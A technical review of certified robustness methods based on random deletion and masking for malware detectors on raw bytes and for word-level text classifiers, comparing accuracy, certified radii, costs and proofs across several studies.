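The unprotected detector took five minutes on the cluster to classify a test set of 13,904 files. Certifying them took 65 hours with byte deletion, or about 17 seconds per file, and 140 hours with deletion of machine instructions. Masking took 210 hours. On a second collection of 27,832 files and a different machine, byte deletion at a rate of 97% took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file, compared with four minutes for the unprotected detector. These delays may be acceptable for a suspicious file in quarantine, but hardly for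 every file that a computer opens.

For text, Huang and colleagues found deletion about three times faster than RanMASK, which masks words, in both prediction and certification. At a deletion rate of 90%, the copies are a tenth of the original length, but the speedup is smaller than tenfold, probably because each run of the language model has some fixed overhead.

*AdaptDel* also needs 5,000 runs per text, but it has no single formula for the radius, so the certifier tries radii of 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each radius, it checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions with that total. There are 66 combinations for ten edits. Each check is extra arithmetic on vote bounds already computed, so it requires no more runs of the classifier.

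### Replacing most of the sampling with a cheap test

Zargarbashi and colleagues consider thousands of runs per input wasteful when most inputs to a deployed system are not attacks. They replace the certificate with a proxy, a quick test that approves or rejects an input at one fixed radius. The proxy draws one random copy of the input and approves the input if the classifier's score for the predicted class exceeds a cut-off. The prediction comes from a vote of 50 copies, which brings the total to 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for their full certificate for images.

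A high score on one copy proves nothing by itself. The guarantee comes from the choice of cut-off, which uses a statistical method called conformal risk control. The method sets a cut-off on a sample of past data so that the average error rate on future data from the same source stays below a limit. It works as follows:

- Collect a few hundred clean inputs, which need no labels, and run the full certificate on each.
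- Draw one random copy of each input and record its score.
- Count a false approval whenever the proxy approves an input that the full certificate could not certify.
- Choose the lowest cut-off at which (1 + false approvals) / (1 + number of inputs) stays within the limit. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next input is a false approval too.

The limit must be lower than the error rate the user tolerates, because an attacker can change the proxy's chance of approving. For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues multiply the tolerated rate by p_del^r, where p_del is the deletion rate and r is the radius. If the tolerated rate is 5%, p_del is 0.9 and r is 1, the limit is 4.5%, which allows at most 17 false approvals in 400 calibration texts.

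A test on AG-News used the certificate from *CERT-ED* as the full certificate. Answers that were both correct and accepted by the proxy became rare as the radius grew.

| Radius in words | Full certificate: correct and certified | Proxy: correct and approved | False approvals, share of all texts | False approvals, share of approved texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% | 4.1% | 9% |
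| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

The last column follows from their figures. The 5% limit is on wrong approvals as a share of all texts, and the proxy stays within it at every radius. The method does not limit the share of approvals that are wrong, which is what a user who sees an approval wants to know. At five edits, the full certificate fails to confirm almost three quarters of the approvals. There may be no attack on any of those texts, but an approval is very weak evidence that none exists.

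The full certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, but Zargarbashi and colleagues claim only that the proxy protects against r inserted words. Even that claim does not follow from their derivation, because they reverse the direction of the edits. They take a bound from *CERT-ED* that counts the edits from the possible original to the received text and apply it to the edits from the clean text to the altered one.

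With the direction corrected, the factor p_del^r covers an attacker who *deletes* up to r words. Random deletion removes those words from the clean text with probability p_del^r, so deleting them in advance can raise the chance of approval by at most a factor of 1/p_del^r. Inserted words are more dangerous because they can remain in the copy and raise its score. At a deletion rate of 0.9, at least one of five inserted words survives in 41% of copies, so the proxy could approve a text 41% of the time that it never approves when clean.

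The full certificate leaves 85.4% of the texts uncertified at five edits, so the corrected bound on the average false-approval rate against five insertions is above 35% instead of 5%. Real classifiers are unlikely to have a rate that high, but the argument supports the 5% limit only against deletions.

Even where the derivation is right, the method limits only the average rate of false approvals and doesn't prove that any single approval is correct, so errors can concentrate in some classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, about 6% of the proxy's approvals were false at one radius, but 12% were false for cats and deer. The guarantee also requires that clean inputs keep coming from the same source as the calibration data and that the attacker cannot predict the random copy.

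The proxy can also run first, with the full certificate run only on the inputs it rejects. This recovers the lost approvals, but the guarantee still holds only on average because the proxy's wrong approvals remain. On ImageNet photographs, the combination needed 1.3 to 3.8 times fewer runs than the full certificate alone. If the full certificate also took 2,000 runs on AG-News, the combination would reduce the number of runs by a factor of 3.2 at one edit, 1.3 at three and almost nothing at five, where the proxy rejects 95.5% of the texts.

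## Certifying malware detectors on raw bytes

To get a program past a detector, a malware author has to change the file without breaking the program. Every such change inserts, deletes or overwrites bytes, so it can be measured by edit distance. Many of these changes also alter the file's length or shift its contents, which a Hamming certificate does not cover.

Many files within a given edit distance of a malicious program are useless to an attacker because they no longer run or no longer do harm. Huang and colleagues include them all in *RS-Del* because it is hard to specify which files behave like a given program. The guarantee is still valid, but one restricted to working malware might have a larger radius.

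Edit distance can serve as a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Many attacks repeat small local changes, so the distance grows with the number of steps. It is a poor measure for attacks that add megabytes at once.

Deleting bytes at random suits only static detectors, which examine a file without running it. A program that has lost 99% of its bytes will not run, so a detector that monitors running programs would have nothing to observe. Huang and colleagues suggest first recording the program's operating system calls and then deleting entries from that record, but they did not test this.

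### The detectors and the data

The base classifier, MalConv, represents each byte as eight numbers and processes the file with a 500-byte window. It ignores everything after the first two megabytes. The certificate still holds for longer files because one edit moves at most one byte across this limit, and in the proof the effect is no worse than that of a substitution.

Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the detector: one with no protection, one that takes a vote over copies of the file with randomly deleted bytes, and one that takes a vote over copies with randomly masked bytes. Masking gives only a Hamming certificate. For the certification experiments, they tuned every version to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless test files.

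They used two collections of Windows programs, each about half malicious:

- **Sleipnir2** has about 69,500 files. The malware comes from VirusShare, a public repository, and the harmless files come from a single Windows 7 installation with more than 300 software packages.
- **VTFeed** has about 278,000 files, gathered over two weeks in 2020 from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as harmless if none did.

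VTFeed leaves out every file flagged by between 1 and 39 products, which are probably the hardest files to classify. The researchers could not put the dataset on their computing cluster under its terms of use, so they tried only two deletion rates on it.

### Accuracy and certified radius

The table gives the results for byte deletion with a simple majority vote.

| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Median radius as share of file |
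|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No protection | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 0.0052% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | No protection | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.0045% |
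| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.0122% |

On Sleipnir2, deletion rates up to 99.5% reduce accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Huang and colleagues consider 99.5% a good compromise. But because they hold false alarms at 0.5%, nearly all the extra errors are missed malware. The share of malicious files missed rises from 1.8% for the unprotected detector to 6.8% at 99.5% deletion.

The detector loses much more accuracy on VTFeed. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the accuracy figures imply that it misses about 15% of the malware with a deletion rate of 97% and about 26% with a rate of 99%. The small loss on Sleipnir2 therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss on other datasets.

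Huang and colleagues suggest that some clues survive heavy deletion, such as the size of the file, the frequency of each byte value, or a pattern that occurs in several places. They add that malware may be easy to detect in these collections. Sleipnir2's harmless files all come from one installation, which could make such clues unusually reliable in that dataset.

Accuracy drops sharply at a 99.9% deletion rate. The median radius and its share of the file imply that a typical Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, so a copy keeps about 250 of them, or half of one MalConv window. In training, every copy kept at least 500 bytes. The base classifier therefore receives shorter inputs than any it was trained on, which may explain part of the drop.

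At every deletion rate, the median radius is at or just below the theoretical maximum for that rate, so a more confident detector would hardly raise it.

The medians include misclassified files, so certified accuracy is a better measure of useful protection. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector classifies about 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Huang et al., 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports 78% for an existing certificate against 128 substituted bytes.

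Deletion also had higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius when the deletion and masking rates were equal. Very little of this gap can come from the formulas, which give almost the same radius for the same vote share on files this long, so it must come mainly from the base classifiers. The one trained on masked files learned more slowly and still fitted the training data less well at the end of training.

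### Machine instructions as the edit unit

Huang and colleagues repeated the Sleipnir2 experiments with whole machine instructions as the edit unit. The disassembler identifies the instructions, and each byte outside them is its own unit. Deletion therefore never removes only part of an instruction.

At deletion rates up to 99.5%, clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the byte-level figure, and the median radii were identical. At 99.9%, accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 83.7% for bytes, and the median radius was 689 units.

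Huang and colleagues consider the instruction certificate the stronger of the two, because rewriting an instruction of several bytes counts as only one edit. The gain is probably small for a typical file. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius is 0.0589% of the file's units for the instruction certificate and 0.0555% of its bytes for the byte certificate. The typical file must therefore have almost as many units as bytes, so most of it lies outside the instructions that the disassembler found.

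A certificate for instruction edits doesn't automatically cover byte edits. Windows programs usually have instructions of varying length, so inserting one byte can change where the disassembler divides the code that follows, and that single edit may then count as several instruction edits. Certification also took more than twice as long with instructions as with bytes, so bytes are the simpler choice unless the user needs a guarantee about instructions.

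### Thresholds that favour the malicious class

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, Huang and colleagues also lowered the share of votes needed to label a file malicious. The figures in brackets are the ceilings.

| Share of votes needed for "malicious" | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, harmless files | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) | 6.8% |
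| 5% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) | 6.9% |

A threshold of 5% roughly quadruples the median radius for malicious files without reducing detection. Lowering the threshold further brings little benefit. At 1%, the upper limit on the radius rises by more than 300 bytes but the median rises by only four bytes, and at 0.5% the median falls.

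The reason is the limit on false alarms. If 1% of the votes is enough to label a file malicious, the base classifier must almost never vote "malicious" on a copy of a harmless file. Huang and colleagues therefore had to make it vote "malicious" less often, which also made it vote "benign" on more copies of real malware. Here the vote share limits the radius, not the deletion rate. The median radius of 582 corresponds to a proven vote share of only about 96%, compared with more than 99% at the 5% threshold.

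A low threshold helps a defender who wants to know how well known malware could be disguised, but it is less useful to someone who has just received a file labelled "benign". Under the 5% rule, the certificate for that file covers at most 10 edits, so it cannot rule out that the file is a detectable piece of malware with 11 altered bytes.

### How much a radius of 137 bytes protects

A median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the file, though it reaches 9% for some files. Huang and colleagues defend the size of the guarantee by comparing it with YARA, a widely used tool that flags files matching hand-written rules. They ran a commercial rule set from Nextron Systems on a sample of VTFeed files and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could avoid any one of those matches with fewer than 128 edits.

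The comparison shows that small edits matter, but it combines results from two datasets. The rule matches come from VTFeed, where the highest deletion rate tested allows a certified radius of at most 68 bytes. The 128-byte certificates come from Sleipnir2.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) objects that 128 bytes is too little because the best attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues agree that certifying against changes of that size is an open problem. A higher deletion rate will not solve it, because with a simple majority vote, a radius of 10,000 bytes would require deleting all but about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte file in each copy.

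Published attacks give some idea of how robust the detector is beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran five of them against the unprotected detector and against one with a 97% deletion rate, which can certify at most 22 bytes. They tried each attack five times per file and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

Two of the attacks make small changes, with medians of 17 and 58 bytes. They succeeded on at most 1% of files even without protection, so their complete failure against random deletion is not much evidence in its favour. The other three make changes with medians between 17 kilobytes and 2.1 megabytes, far beyond any certified radius. Against these, the results were mixed:

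- When the attacker could inspect the detector, the success rate of one attack fell from 94.1% to 74.5% on VTFeed and from 73.8% to 56.7% on Sleipnir2.
- Another attack became less successful on VTFeed (from 96.0% to 43.9%) but more successful on Sleipnir2 (from 57.9% to 85.3%).
- The attack with the largest changes became less successful on Sleipnir2 (from 99.2% to 54.1%) but more successful on VTFeed (from 76.2% to 100%).

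Huang and colleagues also tested the protected detector on files designed to fool the unprotected one. It missed nearly all of the files with the largest changes, but fewer than 3% of the rest.

In these tests, the dangerous attacks were too large to certify against, and the certificate covered only small ones that were hardly a threat even without it. It is still useful because it also covers small attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it does little for a defender mainly concerned with the strong attacks already in circulation.

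In their attack tests, Gibert and colleagues found random deletion generally less robust than their proposed method, which takes a vote over chunks of the file. However, they set the deletion rate to 3% and attributed that setting to the original study by Huang and colleagues, who had deleted 97% and kept 3% in their attack tests. Gibert and colleagues probably confused the two percentages, so their comparison does not test random deletion as its designers used it. At a deletion rate of 3%, a simple majority vote cannot certify even one edit.

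### Guarantees for blocks of bytes

Another family of certificates covers much larger changes, provided that they are contiguous. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the first two megabytes of a file into equal windows. MalConv classifies each window separately, and a majority vote determines the file's label. An attacker who alters one block shorter than a window can affect at most two windows, because the block can cross at most one boundary.

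Suppose six of eight windows vote "malicious" and two vote "benign". An attacker who flips two votes produces a tie, which counts as malicious, so the classification doesn't change. The certificate is deterministic because the detector checks every window rather than a sample.

This eight-window detector has a clean accuracy of 97.79%, compared with 98.61% for unprotected MalConv. It classifies 40.85% of test files correctly with a guarantee that the classification will not change if a single block of up to 255 kilobytes is altered in any way. With 24 windows, the certified share rises to 53.97%, but clean accuracy falls to 90.24% and the block can be only about 87 kilobytes long.

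These blocks are more than 600 times as long as the median radius for random deletion, but the guarantee requires everything outside the block to stay in place. One byte inserted near the start of the file shifts the contents of every later window, so the attacker may be able to change every vote.

Gibert and colleagues partly solve this problem. They use much smaller chunks, from 512 to 4,096 bytes. They also pad the end of the file's header and of each section (one of the parts into which a Windows program is divided) with zeros until its length is a multiple of the chunk size. Inserting bytes into one section then leaves the chunks of the other sections unchanged.

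On a third collection, with files of up to one megabyte, MalConv with 512-byte chunks had a clean accuracy of 96.06%. Its certified accuracy was 93.49% against an overwritten block a tenth of the file's size and 94.94% against an inserted block of that size. Inserted blocks are easier to withstand because they add votes for the other class without removing any existing votes. The guarantee disappears once the attacker can overwrite half the file or double its length.

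Chunk voting can also protect against scattered substitutions. A typical Sleipnir2 file would have about 490 chunks of 512 bytes, and one overwritten byte changes only one of them. If at least 78% of the chunks vote for the winning class, overwriting any 137 bytes cannot change the result, as long as the section boundaries stay the same. Random deletion therefore has no clear advantage against substitutions, but it also protects against insertions and deletions anywhere in the file. Under chunk voting, one byte inserted at the start of a large section can change every chunk in that section.

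### Later certificates measure other things

More recent work on certified malware detection has moved away from bounding the number of edited bytes. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) observe that only specific transformations change a program's file without changing its behaviour, and they propose a detector whose structure makes it robust to them. These transformations are closer to what attackers do, but the detector has no guarantee against an arbitrary set of edits, however small.

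Other certificates apply to features, numbers that summarise a file, such as byte counts and details of its header. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CertRob (2024), which detects malicious PDF files. The paper's own system represents a Windows program as a list of 2,381 features. It makes 50 altered copies of the list, setting some groups of features to zero and adding random noise to some of the others, and then takes a vote. TheFINAL certificate gives a radius, measured as the Euclidean distance between lists of features.

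Such a radius cannot be converted into a number of edits, because changing one byte may move some features a long way and others not at all. The radius also lacks a valid proof. Giri and colleagues use a formula that assumes Gaussian noise on every feature, but their system adds noise to only a tenth of the features it keeps, so any given feature reaches the classifier unchanged in most copies. If the classifier reacts to a tiny change in that feature, the change could reverse the vote well inside the stated radius.

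## Certifying text classifiers word by word

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extend random deletion from program files to text, with words as the edit unit and the language model RoBERTa as the base classifier. They also derive a new formula for the radius, which gives larger values when the losing votes are spread over several classes.

One edit can replace a word with any string that contains no white space, so a certificate against three edits covers any misspelling of any three words. Huang and colleagues did not test the method with characters as the unit.

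### A radius that uses the runner-up's votes

The majority requirement in *RS-Del* is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. Huang and colleagues chose it because it avoids estimating the runner-up's share. *CERT-ED* describes *RS-Del* as limited to two classes, but *RS-Del* also covers more, with the same majority requirement.

Write μ₂ for the runner-up's vote share on the received text x, and μ₂′ for the same class's share on a possible original x′. As before, n_sub, n_ins and n_del count the edits that turn x′ into x. The proof needs an upper limit on μ₂′, and the pairing of deletion patterns supplies one:

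- Patterns for x′ that have a partner repeat votes already cast on x, multiplied by p_del^(n_del − n_ins). They give the runner-up at most that factor times μ₂.
- Patterns for x′ without a partner keep at least one word outside the common subsequence. At most n_sub + n_del words of x′ lie outside it, so these patterns have a total probability of at most 1 − p_del^(n_sub + n_del). The proof assumes that they all vote for the runner-up.

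Together these give

μ₂′ ≤ p_del^(n_del − n_ins) · μ₂ + 1 − p_del^(n_sub + n_del).

For r substitutions, the upper limit becomes μ₂ + (1 − p_del^r), and the lower limit on the predicted class's share is still μ − (1 − p_del^r). The predicted class therefore leads on x′ by at least

μ − μ₂ − 2(1 − p_del^r).

The factor of 2 appears because a run in which a changed word survives can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Setting the lead to zero and solving for r gives

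r = floor( log((2 + μ₂ − μ)/2) / log p_del ).

No other class can overtake either, because every other rival starts with at most μ₂.

Suppose the deletion rate is 0.9, the winner has 70% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%. After three substitutions the winner still has at least 42.9% and the runner-up has at most 37.1%, so the prediction does not change. A fourth substitution could reverse the order, so the radius is 3. The earlier formula gives 2 because it requires the winner to keep more than half of the vote, which is not guaranteed after three substitutions.

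Substitutions are still the worst case. With the same vote shares, the guaranteed lead is 5.8 percentage points after three substitutions, 16.6 after three deletions and 45.1 after three insertions. If the attacker can only insert words, the certified radius is 8, up from 4 under the earlier formula.

With two classes, μ₂ equals 1 − μ and the new formula reduces to the old one, so it adds nothing for spam filters or classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative. The maximum radius at each deletion rate also stays the same, because a unanimous vote has no runner-up.

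### Accuracy and radius on five datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five English text datasets. AG-News covers four topics, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. They added Spam-assassin (spam detection), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news) because attackers have more reason to target classifiers for these tasks. Each cell in the table gives the clean accuracy, followed in brackets by the median certified radius in words.

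| Dataset | Average words | No protection | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% (2) | 91.72% (3) | 87.75% (3) | 25.05% (0) |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 89.60% (1) | 88.26% (2) | 85.58% (3) | 68.02% (6) |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% (3) | 97.81% (6) | 97.81% (10) | 84.19% (25) |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 98.85% (3) | 98.28% (6) | 96.11% (10) | 86.89% (19) |
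| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 95.60% (2) | 93.18% (5) | 92.07% (8) | 85.81% (16) |
| Largest possible radius | – | – | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

Huang and colleagues pick a rate of 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other three datasets as the best compromise. At those rates, accuracy drops from 94.84% to 93.33% on AG-News, from 93.47% to 88.26% on IMDB and from 94.22% to 92.07% on SatNews. The median radius is 2 for AG-News and IMDB and 8 for SatNews.

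These radii are much smaller than the median of 137 bytes for malware, but they cover a larger share of the input. Two words are about 5% of an average AG-News item, and eight words are about 2% of a SatNews article, while 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a file.

On AG-News, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy by four points and leaves the median radius at 3. At a rate of 99%, most copies are empty and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics.

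At a deletion rate of 90%, the median radius on IMDB is 2, compared with 6 on Spam-assassin, even though the reviews are about as long as the Spam-assassin messages. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment of a review. Deletion can remove that word and leave the one it negates. At a rate of 90%, both words of "not good" survive in 1% of copies, while "good" survives without "not" in 9%. The votes are divided accordingly. A radius of 2 means that the certifier could prove a lower bound of between 69% and 77.1% on the winning class's share. Clues to spam are probably scattered through the message, so almost any fragment contains some.

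Low deletion rates provide little certified robustness. At 50%, the median radius is 0 on all five datasets, because a radius of 1 would require a unanimous vote, and no finite sample can prove that the vote is unanimous. At 80%, accuracy on SatNews is higher than without protection, perhaps because random fragments give the model more varied training examples.

The average time to certify a text on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, ranged from 2.4 seconds for AG-News to 5.8 seconds for SatNews.

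### Comparing a deletion radius with a masking radius

The main competitor is RanMASK, which masks a fixed share of the words and certifies against substitutions only. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certify more than half of the AG-News texts against changes to any five words. For that result, *MaskPure* (2024) lists a clean accuracy of 91.1% at a masking rate of 90%.

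Because a Levenshtein certificate covers more than a Hamming certificate of the same radius, Huang and colleagues compare the two by the number of texts that each covers, which they call the certified cardinality. For a text of n words, a vocabulary of V words and a Hamming certificate of radius r, it is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)·(V − 1) + … + C(n, r)·(V − 1)^r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n positions. No comparably simple formula exists for Levenshtein distance, because different sets of edits can produce the same text. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound instead, the count for a text that repeats a single word, since such texts have the fewest neighbours. They estimate that it is too low by about a factor of ten.

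They set V to 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. For a 38-word text and a radius of 2, the Hamming certificate covers about 1.8 trillion texts and the Levenshtein certificate at least 5.6 trillion. The choice of V affects only this comparison, and the certificate holds for any inserted string, including strings that are in no vocabulary.

The next table compares the two methods at a rate of 90%. Because the counts are so large, it gives their base-10 logarithms.

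| Dataset | Masking: accuracy | Masking: median radius | Masking: log of cardinality | Deletion: accuracy | Deletion: median radius | Deletion: log of cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 92.43% | 4 | 22.91 | 91.72% | 3 | 18.65 |
| IMDB | 86.87% | 2 | 14.02 | 88.26% | 2 | 14.49 |
| Spam-assassin | 97.65% | 6 | 37.49 | 97.81% | 6 | 38.66 |
| LUN | 97.91% | 6 | 34.51 | 98.28% | 6 | 37.94 |
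| SatNews | 92.09% | 4 | 27.84 | 93.18% | 5 | 35.08 |

Deletion does better than masking in both accuracy and cardinality on the four datasets with longer texts. At equal accuracy on SatNews, *CERT-ED* reports certificates up to 10^10 times larger than those of masking. But each extra word of radius multiplies the cardinality by a few million there, so this factor corresponds to only between one and two extra words.

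Cardinality also understates the difference that matters most to a user. In the 38-word example, a certificate that covers insertions and deletions has only about three times the cardinality of a substitution-only certificate with the same radius, but the substitution-only certificate doesn't hold if an attacker adds a word.

On AG-News, masking does better on both measures. Huang and colleagues note that masks preserve the text's length and the position of each surviving word, which helps when few words are left. The number of surviving words probably matters too, since masking always leaves the same number visible, while deletion at 90% leaves one word or none in nearly one in ten copies of a 38-word item. For short texts, a user must therefore choose between a larger radius against substitutions and a smaller one that also covers insertions and deletions.

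### Tests with real attacks

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with deletion and masking rates of 90%. To save time, they based each prediction on a vote of 100 copies. Clare and BAE-I can insert words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The table shows the share of texts still classified correctly after three of the attacks, in the order no protection / masking / deletion.

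| Dataset | Clare | BAE-I | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 29.5 / 77.3 / 67.9% | 58.5 / 79.6 / 78.1% | 22.1 / 48.5 / 56.1% |
| IMDB | 50.3 / 85.5 / 82.3% | 28.1 / 81.9 / 71.1% | 8.0 / 53.0 / 54.0% |
| Spam-assassin | 92.1 / 95.4 / 95.2% | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.9% | 36.2 / 93.9 / 95.5% |
| LUN | 91.5 / 93.8 / 95.3% | 80.1 / 96.4 / 96.6% | 64.6 / 90.5 / 93.9% |
| SatNews | 84.5 / 91.2 / 93.2% | 58.6 / 91.2 / 91.7% | 50.7 / 80.7 / 83.5% |

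Deletion did better than masking on every dataset against the three attacks that replace or misspell words, by up to 9.3 percentage points. Against the insertion attacks, masking did better on the three datasets with the shortest texts, even though deletion has a certificate against insertions and masking has none. The largest gaps were 9.4 points for Clare on AG-News and 10.8 points for BAE-I on IMDB.

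Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of queries. An attack tests changes by querying the classifier repeatedly. They stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. A classifier that uses deletion answers faster, so the attacker could try more changes in that time. On AG-News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries against the deletion classifier and 4,253 against the masking classifier. On IMDB, most Clare and BAE-I attacks on the masking classifier reached the time limit.

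A second experiment fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues tested both defences on altered texts that had fooled the unprotected model, so query speed played no part. On the Clare texts from AG-News, deletion classified 90.3% correctly and masking 90.4%. But these texts were made to fool the unprotected model, so the result does not show how the defences would compare if an attacker could query each equally often.

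The time limit also weakens the evidence where deletion appears to do better. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either defence timed out, so the figures of 93.2% and 91.2% are the clean accuracies. These tests therefore don't show which defence is harder to fool with insertions. A fairer comparison would give the attacker the same number of queries against both.

### Other certificates for words

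*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which preceded *CERT-ED*, claimed the first certificates against all of the common word-level attacks: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. For insertions, it reports certified accuracies between 71.4% and 94.4%, depending on the dataset, model and noise level. *CERT-ED* excludes Text-CRS from its comparison on the grounds that Text-CRS's insertion and deletion certificates have radius 0 in edit distance for any text of more than two words.

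The disagreement comes from how Text-CRS measures a change. It represents a text as a table with n rows, each holding the embedding (a list of numbers) for one word. Shorter texts get padding rows at the end. An attack has to keep the total distance the rows move within one radius and the change to their contents within another.

Suppose a text fills all n rows and the attacker deletes the first word. The other n − 1 words each move up one row, and the padding that replaces the deleted word moves n − 1 rows to the end. The total movement is 2(n − 1). According to Huang and colleagues, the radius for movement cannot exceed n, even if the vote is unanimous. Deleting the first word of a 43-row text causes a movement of 84, which is more than the maximum radius of 43, so the certificate does not cover it.

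For deletions, this objection applies to the radius that Zhang and colleagues state, and a better proof might remove the objection. When certifying insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles all the rows at random before each vote. The original order of the rows therefore cannot affect the result, so a proof does not need to limit how far they move.

Insertions would remain a problem, because an edit-distance certificate has to cover every possible new word, and the embedding of an arbitrary word can be too far from that of the word it displaces. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a radius of 2, their classifier based on BERT, another pretrained language model, withstands about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words and about 11% of those drawn from the 50 closest.

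More recently, *RobustMask* (2025) used masking to protect models that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it for classifiers built on large language models. *CluCERT* first uses a language model to pick out the most informative words, then makes copies of the text in which synonyms replace some of them. It discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group of copies and takes a vote over the rest.

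The resulting radius counts substitutions among the selected words, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. The proof also has a gap for substitutions. It assumes that the filled-in words depend only on the visible words, but the system needs each hidden word to find a synonym for it. A word planted by an attacker can therefore influence even a copy in which that word is masked.

### When an edit changes the right answer

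If changing one word changes the correct label, as with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", a classifier with a certified radius of 1 at either text must mislabel one of them. More generally, suppose two texts have different correct labels and are d edits apart. If the classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii must add up to less than d, because otherwise some text would lie within both radii and would need both labels.

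Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection relies more on features of the whole text. A small radius on film reviews is therefore not always a weakness of the method. A radius of 6 is useful for spam detection because a spam message usually remains spam after six words are changed.

Some researchers avoid the problem by certifying only against synonym substitutions. This excludes most edits that change the meaning, but it also excludes insertions and deletions. The defender has to know which synonyms the attacker will use, and Zeng and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Edit distance needs no list of synonyms, but it measures changes in wording, so *AdaptDel* calls it a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

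## Matching the deletion rate to the length of the text

The experiments in *CERT-ED* use one deletion rate for every text in a dataset, which suits only texts of roughly average length. In their slides for *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the headline "Money Funds Fell in Latest Week". At a deletion rate of 90%, all six words disappear in 53% of copies. At the same rate, a 1,000-word article keeps about 100 words, probably more than the classifier needs, but its certified radius cannot exceed 6.

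The table splits the *CERT-ED* results for a 90% deletion rate by text length. The radii follow from the certified cardinalities that Huang and colleagues report for each quarter of the test texts.

| Dataset | Quarter | Average words | Accuracy, no protection | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Shortest | 27 | 93.62% | 89.37% | 2 |
| AG-News | Longest | 51 | 95.88% | 93.06% | 4 |
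| IMDB | Shortest | 92 | 94.74% | 88.94% | 2 |
| IMDB | Longest | 461 | 89.51% | 87.28% | 3 |
| Spam-assassin | Shortest | 74 | 98.01% | 97.68% | 5 |
| Spam-assassin | Longest | 396 | 97.97% | 96.96% | 6 |
| LUN | Shortest | 85 | 99.26% | 97.16% | 5 |
| LUN | Longest | 404 | 99.50% | 99.26% | 6 |

On every dataset except Spam-assassin, deletion reduces accuracy more for the shortest texts than for the longest. On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median radius already reaches its maximum of 6 in the second-shortest quarter of texts, so it does not increase for longer texts.

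### A rate that rises with length

AdaptDel, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, sets the deletion rate for a text of |x| words to

ψ(x) = max( p_lb, p · (1 − k/|x|) ).

Here p_lb is the minimum rate and p is the rate that very long texts approach. With p = 1, the second term sets a rate that leaves k words on average, whatever the text's length. In the main experiments, p_lb is 0.9 and k is a tenth of the dataset's mean length (23 for a mean of 230 words), so a text of average length gets the same rate as before.

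| Words in text | Deletion rate | Words kept, on average | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 6 |
| 230 | 90% | 23 | 6 |
| 460 | 95% | 23 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 23 | 29 |

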